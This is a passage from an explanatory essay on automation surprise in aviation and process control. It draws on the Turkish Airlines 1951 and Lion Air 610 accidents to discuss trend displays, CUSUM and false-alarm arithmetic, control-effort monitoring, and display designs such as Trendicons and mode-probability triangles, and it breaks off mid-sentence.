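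If that explanation is right, the arrow, like the number beside it, could help only a pilot who looked at it. Dekker writes that after the accident Boeing in effect advised crews to mistrust the machine and stare harder at it. He objected, citing Bainbridge, that people are poor monitors of automation. The same objection would apply to a more elegant arrow unless something drew the pilot's eyes to it at the right moment.

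The Dutch Safety Board was harder on the crew, blaming the loss of speed partly on their failure to monitor airspeed and the angle of the nose. It also noted that the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach if they hadn't finished the checklist by 1,000 feet. Dekker thought that an unfinished checklist was a weak reason to abandon an approach that otherwise looked good, and that many crews finish reading it and land safely.

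The two accounts can be reconciled. The crew had no way to work out why the engines were at idle, but a pilot doesn't need to know anything about altimeters to see that 130 knots is too slow. Dekker's explanation of why the pilots were looking elsewhere doesn't remove this advantage of watching airspeed.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the sea off West Java about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Here the automation worked against the captain, who kept correcting it for several minutes.

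The MAX had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the main wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It operates only in manual flight with the flaps up. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, notes that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. On flight 610, the left sensor for the wing's angle to the air read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS lowered the nose even though the angle wasn't too steep.

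The captain's stick shaker started at take-off and ran for most of the flight. Messages warned that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33 UTC, and automatic trim then moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The recorded trim setting fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units (lower is more nose-down). The captain trimmed nose-up for five seconds. From 23:22:45, KNKT records a descent of up to 3,570 feet per minute and a loss of about 600 feet.

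The trim therefore began to move as much as 12 seconds before the recorded descent. The real lead was probably shorter, since an aircraft takes a little time to reach such a rate of descent. Trim may also not have been the only cause, because the aircraft had just banked to 35 degrees and retracted its flaps, both of which reduce the lift that holds it up. Still, the order fits the mechanics, because the stabiliser has to move before it can lower the nose.

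Extending the flaps again disabled MCAS. The flaps were fully up again at 23:25:27, although the cockpit recording contains no discussion of raising them. Over about the next three minutes, MCAS activated 13 times, for one to seven seconds each time, and the crew trimmed back after each activation. At 23:25:40, for instance, six seconds of automatic trim took the setting to 4.67 units, and eight seconds of counter-trim brought it back to 6.27. KNKT's entries for that period add up to about 56 seconds of automatic nose-down trim and about 75 seconds of nose-up trim from the pilots.

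### Force, handover and the dive

Control force helps explain why the flight path stayed under control for so long. When the stabiliser moves nose-down, a pilot who wants to hold his height has to pull harder on the control column until he trims the force away. AirInsight, an aviation website, reproduces a finding that the crew reacted to this increasing force and not to the MCAS activation. Force was an early sign during these minutes, and the captain seems to have acted on it before the flight path moved far.

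Only the captain could feel the force. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that he never mentioned his trimming aloud, and that the first officer, busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, may have had no idea of the struggle. They suggest that the captain may not have been fully conscious of it either, since the stick shaker had been shaking his hands since take-off. After 21 MCAS activations, he asked the first officer to take control, again without mentioning the trim. The aircraft was properly trimmed at that moment, but MCAS then activated again and the first officer did not trim back enough.

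Fortune (2018), which covered the flight data before KNKT's final report, said the pilots seemed to counter the trim less aggressively in about the last 30 seconds. The aircraft lost about 5,000 feet in about 20 seconds, while the pilots pulled on the column with up to 100 pounds of force. If both durations are roughly right, the pilots' weaker response began perhaps ten seconds before the steepest part of the dive. The force is less clearly an early sign here, because in the data Fortune described, the column became harder to pull during the dive itself.

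Pulling harder didn't stop the trim. Barshi and colleagues explain that on this aircraft, pulling back on the column normally cuts off a nose-down trim movement, for example if the autopilot fails. Boeing's design disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active. The captain's thumb switch interrupted MCAS but didn't turn it off.

### What a trim trend would have added

The pilots would have learned very little from the simplest trim trend. Over ten seconds, the direction kept reversing as MCAS and the captain took turns adjusting the trim. Over three minutes, the setting after the captain's corrections drifted only from about 6.2 to 5.6 units, which looks almost steady. Both trends would have been accurate, but neither would have shown that the captain was correcting the same fault about every 15 seconds.

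A running total of automatic nose-down trim would have been more revealing. At the rate of the early activations, roughly a quarter of a unit per second, 56 seconds of this trim adds up to about 14 units, and the stabiliser had started near 6. Only the captain's counter-trim kept it from reaching its limit. A first officer who saw that total before the handover would at least have known that he had to keep countering the automatic trim.

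It's hard to say how much a trend display would have helped. The crew already had a trim indicator, a stick shaker and several warning messages, and the first officer was struggling to find the right checklist. They might not have read another display. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, used the cutout switches to stop the electric trim and landed safely, without a trend display or any knowledge of MCAS. Their success shows that pilots could solve the problem with the existing cues, though it doesn't prove that those cues were adequate.

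The running total is most clearly useful to the people who assessed the design. According to the findings in AirInsight, the safety assessment for MCAS assumed that pilots could control each activation with the column alone and then trim away the force. The simulator tests never included an activation that reached the full 2.5-degree limit. The assessors considered single activations, but the accident came from a long series of them.

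### Choosing the variable after the event

Knowing how both flights ended makes it easy to pick airspeed for flight 1951 and cumulative trim for flight 610. Dekker warns of this hindsight bias and, like Woods and Sarter, distinguishes data that were available from data the crew could readily make sense of.

The crew of Flight 1951 could have watched many other signals. The two radio altimeters disagreed, the guidance bars had vanished from the captain's display, the thrust levers stayed at idle and the autopilot was trimming the nose up. The last two could have seemed normal at the time, though all four look like clues now. A 737 on a fully automatic approach normally trims nose-up at 400 feet, and Dekker thinks the crew could have taken the trimming as a sign that the altimeter was working. Idle thrust was also what they wanted for the first 70 seconds.

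One partial check is to apply the lesson of one accident to the other. After Amsterdam, an engineer might have made airspeed more prominent, but that would have done little for the Lion Air crew because it would have drawn more attention to a false problem. At one point their two airspeed readings were 306 and 318 knots while an automatic voice warned that the speed was too low.

It also matters whether anyone had chosen the variable before the accident. Boeing's normal procedures already required crews to monitor course, vertical path and speed whenever the autopilot was flying, so airspeed on approach was an established variable to watch. The idea of watching a running total of automatic trim comes mostly from hindsight. It may still be a good idea, but flight 610 can't count as independent evidence for it, because the accident suggested it.

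Two accidents also can't show how often the same trends appear on flights that end well. The radio altimeter on the Turkish aircraft had malfunctioned on earlier flights, and at least one pilot dealt with it by switching off the autopilot and autothrottle. He didn't report it because no warning flag had appeared. In a fair test of a trend display, researchers would choose the variable and its limit in advance, apply them to thousands of ordinary flights as well as to accidents, and count how often the display flagged a problem when nothing was wrong.

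## Why would a trend warn earlier than an alarm or a mode label?

A display that flagged every small movement would warn users early, but they would soon learn to ignore it. The case for watching trends therefore depends on how much earlier they give warning and how many false warnings they give. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of both.

### What Woods and Sarter asked for

Woods and Sarter wanted new feedback about automation to have three properties. It should be transition-oriented, giving pilots better information about events and mode changes. It should be future-oriented, highlighting what should happen next and when, because the displays of the time mostly showed the current configuration. And it should be pattern-based, so pilots could spot something abnormal at a glance instead of reading and combining separate numbers.

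A trend display meets only part of this request. An arrow for falling airspeed shows where the speed is heading, and a pilot may be able to read it at a glance, but it doesn't show the active mode or what the automation will do next. In the missed descent from 29,000 feet, height and speed were steady throughout the cruise, so their trends would have given no warning. A display of the next planned event might have helped, because the flight computer was planning a descent from the wrong altitude.

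Woods and Sarter come closest to recommending trends when they discuss automation that is near the limit of its authority, the range of action its designers allow it. They ask how a system could show that it is moving towards a limit, instead of just sounding an alarm when it crosses one. They consider simple threshold alarms "not smart enough" because designers often set the thresholds too late or too early. They want feedback that escalates gradually or in stages.

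Woods and Sarter don't propose calculating a rate of change, projecting it forward or testing whether the change is real. Bainbridge had earlier come closer to that when she proposed monitoring unusual movement. Most of the tools for meeting Woods and Sarter's request with rates and statistical tests come from industrial quality control.

Trends warn earlier than mode labels less consistently than they do alarms. A label changes only when the mode does, so it can lag behind a trend, as it did on the 737 that left vertical speed mode to protect its airspeed. But on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the label "RETARD" appeared about 66 seconds before the speed fell below the selected value. That label was ambiguous, though, while a speed that is below its target and still falling is hard to mistake for normal.

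### Time to the limit

The simplest use of a trend is to estimate how long a variable will take to reach a limit:

time to limit = (limit − current value) / rate of change

Suppose a tank is 60% full, its alarm sounds at 80%, and the level is rising by 0.5 percentage points a minute. The alarm will sound in (80 − 60) / 0.5, or 40 minutes. An operator who learns of the rise straight away has 40 minutes more to respond than one who waits for the alarm.

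By the same formula, one threshold can be too early in some cases and too late in others. Say the tank overflows at 100% and the operator needs ten minutes to stop the inflow. If the level rises 0.5 points a minute, the alarm at 80% comes 40 minutes before the overflow, so early that a busy operator may put it aside and forget it. If the level rises 5 points a minute, the alarm comes four minutes before, which is too late. Moving the threshold to improve one case makes the other worse.

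A warning based on time avoids that choice. If it is set for 15 minutes before the tank overflows, it will sound at 92.5% for the slow rise and at 25% for the fast one. It could also escalate, as Woods and Sarter wanted, for example with a quiet mark on the display at 30 minutes and a sound at 15. A tank that stays at 85% all day would never set it off.

### Telling a trend from noise

The calculation assumes a known rate, but sensor noise makes a rate harder to measure than a level. Suppose each reading of the tank scatters around the true level with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point. A rise of 0.5 points between two readings is then smaller than the scatter, so the operator learns almost nothing by comparing them.

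A longer run of readings gives a better estimate. The usual method is to fit a straight line through the last n readings and use its slope as the rate. If the readings are a time Δt apart and their errors are independent, the standard error of the slope, which is its typical error, is

σ √(12 / (n(n² − 1))) / Δt

The n³ under the root is why the window matters so much. More readings average out more noise, and a longer window also gives the line a longer base, so doubling the number of readings cuts the error by a factor of nearly three. With one reading a minute, the figures for the tank are:

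| Readings | Standard error of the slope (points per minute) | True rise in standard errors | Chance of detection with a limit of 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 94% |

The last column gives the chance that the fitted slope exceeds three standard errors, a common threshold for treating a change as real. This test would usually miss the rise with five readings but detect it with ten. Ten readings take nine minutes, so the operator learns of the problem about 31 minutes before the level reaches 80%.

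The time to the limit can be estimated much less precisely than the trend can be detected. After ten readings the level is 64.5% and the best estimate is another 31 minutes, but allowing two standard errors either way on the slope gives a range of 22 to 55 minutes. After five readings the best estimate is 36 minutes, but the same allowance gives a range from 16 minutes to never reaching the limit, because the slope could be slightly negative. A display that showed only "36 minutes" would suggest far more precision than the estimate has.

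Noise therefore limits how early a trend can give a reliable warning. A short window reacts quickly but makes scatter look like movement, while a long one is reliable but slow. A more precise sensor or more frequent readings can reduce this trade-off. However, reading the same sensor ten times as often helps less than the formula suggests if neighbouring readings share the same error, as when a wave sloshing across the tank raises several readings in a row.

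### Adding up small departures

A fitted slope isn't the only way to use past readings. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far the readings have been above normal:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k), with an alarm when S > h

Here x is the latest reading and μ is the normal level. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary scatter from building up, and the total never falls below zero. The threshold h is how large the total must get to trigger the alarm. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, recommends the method for detecting small shifts, including gradual drift. By default, JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect.

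For the tank, let μ be 60, k be 0.5 and h be 5. Leaving out the noise makes the steps easier to follow:

| Minute | Level (%) | Amount added | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 61.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 63.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 63.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |

S passes 5 at minute six, 34 minutes before the level reaches 80%. The amount added to S grows each minute because the level keeps moving away from normal.

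Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a much smaller change. They simulated 500 steady readings and then raised the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 (on a different scale from h) detected the shift 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also set off a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay comes from one simulated run and was probably lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average nearer 200.

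Xie and colleagues also describe the theoretical tradeoff between false alarms and delay. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly |log α| / D, where α is the false-alarm rate per reading and D measures how much the change alters the readings. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed noise, D is δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth adds only a fixed number of readings to the delay, about five when the shift is one standard deviation.

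For a steady tank with readings each minute, the usual approximation gives a false alarm about every 16 hours at a threshold of 5 and about every three months at a threshold of 10. In the table above, S passes 10 at minute seven, only one minute after it passes 5. If the level instead shifts up by one point and stays there, the higher threshold delays the alarm by about ten minutes.

### Would a tighter alarm do as well?

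The comparisons so far have overstated the trend's advantage, because the alarm was set at 80%, far above the normal level of 60%. An alarm at 63%, three standard deviations above normal, would also sound after about six minutes of the same rise. For a tank that should always be at 60%, the operator could get most of the benefit of watching the trend by lowering the alarm threshold.

Quality engineers call this kind of tight limit on single readings a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. A simple threshold is therefore a good choice for large, sudden failures. But it ignores earlier readings, which matters most when the change is small. If the tank level shifts to 61% and stays there, an alarm at 63% sounds after 44 readings on average, while the CUSUM with a threshold of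 5 takes about ten.

A tight threshold also won't work when the normal level varies. If the tank usually sits anywhere between 45% and 75%, an alarm at 63% will sound on most days when nothing is wrong. The CUSUM has the same problem because it requires a value for μ, the normal level. A fitted slope doesn't require one, but it will still respond whenever somebody fills the tank on purpose. Airspeed on an approach poses the same difficulty, as flight 1951 showed, so someone has to specify how airspeed should change during the approach.

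A trend has the largest advantage over an alarm when a variable that should be steady moves slowly within a wide normal range. An alarm threshold works about as well when the variable has a single fixed normal value and the change is large.

### Two hundred variables at once

A false alarm every 16 hours sounds tolerable until a control room has 200 tanks, pumps and pressures to watch. Suppose all 200 variables are steady and a computer tests each one every minute for a slope more than three standard errors above zero. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from another maker of statistical software, gives the chance of a false alarm at this limit as 0.00135 on each side, or one in 370 readings for a chart that checks both directions. Checking only for rises gives

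200 × 0.00135 = 0.27 false exceedances a minute

which is 16 an hour or about 390 a day, with nothing wrong anywhere.

These false alarms would come in clusters, because two successive windows of ten readings share nine of them, so a chance run of high values affects several tests. A variable that has just exceeded the limit by chance has roughly a one in six probability of exceeding it again a minute later, compared with one in 740 in a typical minute. The operator would see somewhat fewer separate episodes than the total number of false alarms, but some episodes would last long enough to look like real trends.

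If the plant has one problem a day, fewer than one warning in 300 would be real. People tend to ignore an automated aid that is so often wrong, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. It cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that a person may do better with an automated aid than alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is relatively low. Keeping that rate low is harder when hazards are rare, because a designer who wants to miss very few of them has to accept more false alarms.

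Under the same assumptions, setting the limits at 4.5 standard errors would reduce false warnings across the 200 variables by nearly 400 a day, to about one. Increasing the window from ten readings to 12 would keep the chance of catching the tank's rise at about 93%. This would add two minutes of delay, a small drawback compared with the reduction in false warnings.

In real plants, the variables aren't steady to begin with. Operators start pumps, change set points and move material between tanks, all of which produce real but harmless trends. A stricter statistical limit can't remove these trends, since the variable really is moving. Variables also move together, so starting one pump could set off 20 warnings. Xie and colleagues list dependence across time and between sensors among the main difficulties for current methods. To tell a harmless trend from a dangerous one, the monitor needs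 information about what the plant is supposed to be doing.

Woods and Sarter warn against building such a system by adding an indication for each problem as it comes up. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they leave the crew with more displays, sounds and alarms competing for attention. They want designers to work on related problems as a set, and to test with crews how noticeable each signal should be, when it should appear and how much information it should convey.

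Routine checking is a job for a computer. Bainbridge considered giving operators a screen showing the correct tolerances for each stage of a process, but concluded that they wouldn't watch it if failures were very rare. She added that a computer able to generate those tolerances should also be able to do the monitoring. That still doesn't answer her earlier question of who notices when the monitor itself fails.

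### When the automation hides the trouble

A trend can warn early only if the trouble shows up in the variable somebody is watching, but a control system is meant to keep its variable from moving. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed such difficulties on inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than on too much automation. Woods and Sarter cite him as observing that automation can compensate for trouble silently. The crew may not know about the trouble until the automation is close to its limit, and then has to take over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control, and give the example of ice or engine trouble that makes one wing lift more than the other.

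Imagine ice building up on one wing. The autopilot keeps the wings level with the ailerons, and the growing imbalance uses up another 5% of its aileron authority each minute. Suppose also that the autopilot adds aileron at 10% of its authority a minute for every degree of bank. A bank of half a degree is then enough to make it add the 5% it needs each minute. The bank angle settles at half a degree and stays there while the aileron use climbs:

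| Minute | Aileron authority in use | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.5° |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5° |
| 15 | 75% | 0.5° |
| 20 | 100% | 0.5° |
| 21 | 100% | about 15° |
| 22 | 100% | about 60° |

The last two rows assume that the aircraft rolls at a tenth of a degree a second for each 1% of imbalance the ailerons can't oppose. The outcome is almost perfect for 20 minutes, but within two more minutes the aircraft is nearly on its side. If the autopilot instead disconnects at its limit and the ailerons return to neutral, nothing opposes the imbalance, and the aircraft rolls at 10 degrees a second. It reaches 30 degrees of bank in about three seconds unless a pilot is already holding the controls.

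Here the choice of variable matters more than the choice between an alarm and a trend:

| What the crew or its monitor uses | When it reveals the trouble | Time left before the ailerons reach their limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 30° of bank | 21 minutes 25 seconds | None |
| Trend in bank angle | Just after 20 minutes | None |
| Alarm at 80% of aileron authority | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Trend in aileron use | About 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

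In the last row, turbulence scatters the aileron readings by 5 points, and six readings taken a minute apart give a slope about four times its standard error. But when automation controls a variable well, watching that variable alone is a mistake. Even the crude alarm on aileron use warns earlier than the best trend in bank angle, which stays flat until the ailerons reach their limit.

A sensitive enough test could detect the half-degree bank. If the readings scatter by half a degree, a CUSUM would detect it in about ten minutes. However, the bank depends on how fast the imbalance is growing. It is the same at minute five as at minute 19, so it doesn't show how much authority is left.

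Woods and Sarter compare the autopilot with a good human partner. A first officer who needed more and more aileron to hold the wings level would mention it, and a captain who could see the control wheel might ask about it first. They wanted displays and warnings to show when the automation is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action or approaching the limit of its authority, and when two agents are competing for the same control surface. Two agents competed in this way on Lion Air flight 610, but a single reading of net effort would not have shown it because their efforts nearly cancelled out.

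Monitoring control effort can also produce false alarms. Half aileron may be ordinary in a gusty crosswind and alarming in smooth cruise, so what counts as extreme depends on the situation. Woods and Sarter acknowledged that they had no ready definition of "extreme". They also thought that a sound for every trim movement would probably be excessive, since the crew needs to know about difficulty, not every action. On flight 1951, for instance, idle thrust was at first what the crew wanted. A steady rise in effort without a known reason is better evidence of trouble than a high value by itself.

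Woods later applied the same idea beyond autopilots. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat call it decompensation when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as challenges multiply, and they illustrate it with urban firefighting and crisis management. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, adds the risk that an organisation's responses become too slow and stale to keep up with events. In a large fire, the equivalent of control effort might be the share of available crews already committed, which can reach 100% before the fire spreads to the building next door.

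### Where a straight line misleads

The aileron example also shows that projection can mislead. At minute 19, extending the bank angle's trend in a straight line gives half a degree indefinitely, while extending the trend in aileron use correctly puts the limit one minute away. Projection works for aileron use because nothing is holding it steady, whereas the bank angle stays steady only as long as the autopilot has aileron left to use.

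Even an uncontrolled variable may speed up. If the tank's rate of filling starts at 0.5 points a minute but doubles every ten minutes, the first projection gives 40 minutes to reach 80%, but the tank takes only about 19. After ten minutes the level is 67% and rising at one point a minute, so a new projection gives 13 minutes when nine remain. Recalculating reduces the error, but each estimate is still too long.

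Projection errs in the other direction when a variable is about to level off. When an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute is 1,000 feet below its selected altitude, a straight-line projection shows it passing through that altitude in 30 seconds, although the autopilot is about to reduce the climb. A warning based on that projection would sound on nearly every flight. A warning based on the planned level-off would not sound on normal flights, and could warn the crew if the aircraft failed to begin levelling off on time.

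Regular cycles are harder to deal with. Suppose the tank normally rises and falls between 55% and 65% once an hour. As it passes 60% on the way up, it is rising at about 0.52 points a minute, almost exactly the rate in the original example. Ten readings would leave little doubt that the level was rising, and a straight line through them would reach 80% in under 40 minutes. But the level would peak at 65% about 15 minutes after passing 60%, then fall, as it does every hour.

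## Which variables should be watched, and how should their trends be shown?

A straight-line projection is useful only to somebody who knows how the variable normally behaves, and nobody can keep that in mind for several hundred variables, so somebody has to choose a few to watch. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, studied what supervisors need by comparing process plants with military units that operate unmanned vehicles. They worried that supervisors learn about developing trouble late, from alarms. They don't discuss automation surprise, which involves a similar delay in a different setting.

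Process plants had relied on supervisory control since the 1970s, when computerised control systems moved operators into central control rooms. The armed forces were just starting to use it in 2013, when a single drone still needed two or more people and the plan was for one person to supervise several drones. Smallman and Cook wanted the military to learn from the plants' experience before it bought similar displays.

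### Monitoring before and after the alarm

In 2011 Smallman and Cook interviewed specialists at a large oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas. The following year they interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned military systems on four site visits across the United States. From these interviews they drew a flow chart of how people monitored, which was essentially the same in both fields. The operator waits for an alarm, then diagnoses the problem and acts on it. Smallman and Cook call this reactive monitoring. Its main drawback is that the operator has to diagnose the problem under time pressure, often while more alarms arrive that give little information about the cause. A plant run this way can also spend much of its time in some state of alarm instead of near its best operating point.

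Smallman and Cook contrast this with a second flow chart, for proactive monitoring, in which the operator decides beforehand what to look for and treats monitoring as a test of a hypothesis such as "the process is stable". They based the chart on three phases that they credit to Burns's earlier work on proactive monitoring: detect a deviation, predict the problem it will cause, and compensate for it. For a slowly filling tank, the operator would notice that the level is rising when it should be steady, estimate when the tank will overflow, and reduce the inflow in time.

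The reactive chart describes what people did, while the proactive chart is a recommendation that Smallman and Cook based on the interviews, earlier task analyses, the research literature and military doctrine. The recommendation seems sensible, but the interviews can't show that operators who follow it catch more problems.

Operators have wanted trends badly enough to make their own. The usual plant display is an engineering diagram of pipes and instruments with live readings scattered over it, so operators have to remember earlier readings to tell whether a value is rising or falling. According to research that Smallman and Cook cite, nuclear operators printed copies of their control screens and wrote down values to track changes. Other experienced operators added miniature trend graphs to the diagram or built separate screens full of them. The military specialists circled important readings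 on their screens and noted the starting values for comparison.

Smallman and Cook think these workarounds are of limited use, because the extra graphs clutter the diagram and the extra screens give operators more to look at. The workarounds may still be an easy way to find variables to include in a better display. If most of the operators in a control room circle the same four readings, a designer has good reason to start with those four, though operators tend to circle whatever caused trouble last time.

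### The cost of choosing badly

Smallman and Cook list only one drawback of proactive monitoring, which is that it depends on choosing the right indicators. This drawback is serious because a supervisor who concentrates on the wrong ones may find a problem later than he otherwise would have.

Suppose an operator can check ten readings a minute. Checking 200 variables in turn takes 20 minutes, so the operator notices a problem that appears at a random moment after ten minutes on average. If the operator watches only 20 variables, they notice a problem in one of those after one minute on average, but they miss a problem elsewhere until its alarm sounds, which might take 40 minutes. Watching only 20 variables therefore shortens the average delay only if those variables reveal more than about 77% of problems. If they reveal 90%, the average delay falls to about five minutes, but the operator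 still takes 40 minutes to notice one problem in ten.

Reserving one check in ten for the other 180 variables would hardly help, because checking them all once would take three hours. A computer could check them instead, with alarm limits set to keep false alarms rare. The operator would then give early attention to the variables on the short list, and the computer would cover some of what the list leaves out.

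### Ways of choosing

There are at least five ways to pick the variables:

| What to watch | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Airspeed on approach | It matters whatever the cause of the trouble | Automation can hold it steady until shortly before control fails |
| Control effort | Share of aileron in use | It reveals trouble that the automation is hiding | It also rises for harmless reasons |
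| Distance to a limit | Minutes until a tank overflows | It shows how urgent the problem is | Somebody has to know the limit, and the projection may be wrong |
| Distance to a mode change | Knots left before the autopilot changes mode to protect the airspeed | It warns of an indirect mode change | It works only if the trigger is measurable and approaches gradually |
| A variable derived from an analysis of the work | Liquid missing from a tank | It can separate a fault from ordinary operation | It takes expert analysis and often more sensors |

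The clearer sign of trouble is sometimes the outcome, such as airspeed on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, and sometimes the effort, such as aileron use when there is ice on one wing. A designer who doesn't know which kind of trouble to expect should probably show both side by side.

Analysing the work means writing down what the system is for and which physical laws govern it, then asking which quantities would reveal a departure. For a tank, the relevant law is that liquid doesn't disappear:

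unexplained loss = inflow − outflow − rate of increase in the stored volume

In a hypothetical tank, 100 litres a minute flow out and a controller adjusts the inflow to keep the level constant. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every minute. After ten minutes, the level is unchanged but the inflow has risen to 110 litres a minute. An operator who watches control effort will see the rise, but the inflow would rise just as much if another part of the plant drew ten litres a minute more. The operator can distinguish the two cases with the balance, which is the inflow minus the measured outflow and the rate of change in stored volume. With the leak, 110 − 100 − 0 leaves ten litres a minute unexplained, while with the extra demand, 110 − 110 − 0 leaves nothing.

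Subtracting one reading from another combines their errors, so the result is noisier. If each flow meter has a typical error of one litre a minute, their difference has a typical error of 1.4 litres a minute, even if the level reading is perfect. A single check with its threshold set at three times that error would detect the leak after a little over four minutes, which is still early if the controller can hide the leak for an hour.

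This approach may also help engineers choose what to show without relying on hindsight. Before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, an engineer who had listed everything that could move the stabiliser would have had a reason to show automatic and manual trim separately. But the list would have had to include MCAS, so the engineer would have needed to know more about the aircraft than its pilots did.

Smallman and Cook cite process displays based on this kind of analysis, but think their designers paid too little attention to what people can see and remember. That criticism is about how the displays present the variables, so the method for choosing the variables could still be good.

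### Watching for the next mode change

The variable most directly related to automation surprise is the distance to a mode change. One autopilot, for example, leaves vertical speed mode when the airspeed gets too low. If that happens at 250 knots, and the speed is 265 knots and falling by 30 knots a minute, the change is half a minute away. A display could show that countdown, whereas the mode label changes only when the mode does.

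With several possible next modes, a single countdown isn't enough. Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, propose a geometric display for this case. A function scores how well each mode fits the current data, and the scores add up to one. With three modes, the scores fix a point in a triangle whose corners A, B and C are the modes:

point = a × A + b × B + c × C, where a + b + c = 1

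The larger a mode's score, the closer the point is to that mode's corner. A score of one puts the point on the corner, and equal scores put it in the middle.

One of their examples is a hospital's assessment of a new patient, where the corners are "begin triage", "discharge" and "admit". Each question or observation updates the scores. The numbers for this patient are invented:

| Minutes | Begin triage | Discharge | Admit |
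|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The point starts at the first corner, drifts into the middle of the triangle and then moves towards "admit". A nurse who saw this path could start looking for a bed at minute 20, whereas one who saw only the current mode would read "triage" for the whole half hour. Beggs and Tucker suggest that a quiet hospital might admit the patient when the score reaches 0.8 and a very busy one only at 0.95. If the score kept rising at its latest rate, this patient would reach 0.95 about five minutes later.

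*A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (Beggs and Tucker, 2021) develops its mathematics for physical control systems and gives the example of a self-driving racing car with one mode for the straight and another for the curve. On a track one kilometre long, the score for "curve" starts to rise at 375 metres and reaches one at 625. The car prepares to change mode when the score for "straight" drops below 0.9, at 400 metres, and the change becomes urgent below 0.6, at 475 metres. Beggs and Tucker also recommend different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, because a system hovering around a single threshold would switch back and forth. A display that warned of approaching mode changes would need the same precaution to avoid flickering.

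Between the two modes, the racing car slows gradually from 120 to 80 kilometres an hour, in step with the score. By Beggs and Tucker's formula, it is still doing 100 when the curve begins at 500 metres. This late braking results from their deliberately simple controller, not a flaw in their mathematics. But it shows a limit of the display, because a passenger could watch the mode change approach exactly on schedule without learning that the car brakes late.

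Applying the idea to an autopilot raises another difficulty. Beggs and Tucker want the point to show the assessment that the system uses to make its decisions, so that observers can rely on it. But autopilots commonly change mode when fixed conditions are met, without calculating how well each mode fits. A designer could invent scores for the display, for example from the gap between the airspeed and its limit, but these scores would be the designer's interpretation of the autopilot's logic and could be wrong in cases the designer hadn't considered.

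The path also gives little warning if the scores jump, as they may when a sensor fails, but the point's position might still help. On flight 1951, a triangle for the autothrottle would presumably have shown the point in the landing corner while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet, which is harder to mistake for an ordinary descent than the word "RETARD".

The number of modes is a further problem. Four modes need a solid tetrahedron, which can represent 15 single or combined modes, and ten modes would need nine dimensions. A practical display would have to show just the current mode and its likeliest successors, which could again leave out the one that matters. Beggs and Tucker partly allow for this with a second number for how far the evidence supports the whole set of displayed modes. In their illustration, the point is green at 95%, orange at 85% and red at 65%. Red means that the supervisor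 should not put much trust in the point's position.

Both papers are theoretical. Their examples illustrate the mathematics but don't test whether people can read the triangle or whether it would reduce automation surprise.

### From a graph to an icon

The simplest way to show trends in the chosen variables is to plot each one against time. Smallman and Cook wanted something faster to read. In their group's earlier experiments with naval displays, people were poor at noticing important changes on a live picture, and an instant-replay tool made them even worse at it. They did far better when the computer picked out the changes, although they underestimated how much this helped. Smallman and Cook concluded that a display shouldn't just reproduce events realistically and leave people to find the changes.

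For process plants they designed a small symbol called a Trendicon, which replaces the reading or graph for one variable. It has four main features:

| Feature | What it shows | In their example |
|---|---|---|
| A bar like a thermometer | How far the value is from normal, and on which side | Above normal |
| A triangle | The direction of the trend | Rising |
| The outline | Whether the situation is getting worse | Bold, so getting worse |
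| The fill colour | Whether the variable has reached an alarm state | Grey, so not yet (otherwise yellow or red) |

An operator who wants more detail can zoom from the symbol into the underlying trend.

The outline probably adds the most, because a slope by itself doesn't distinguish trouble from recovery. If a variable's normal value is 50, a rise from 65 to 70 makes things worse and a rise from 30 to 35 makes them better, yet both graphs slope upwards. Cook, Rieth and Ngo (2015), in *Displays for Effective Human-Agent Teaming*, argue that none of the standard formats they examined shows directly that a trend is worsening. The underlying rule is simple:

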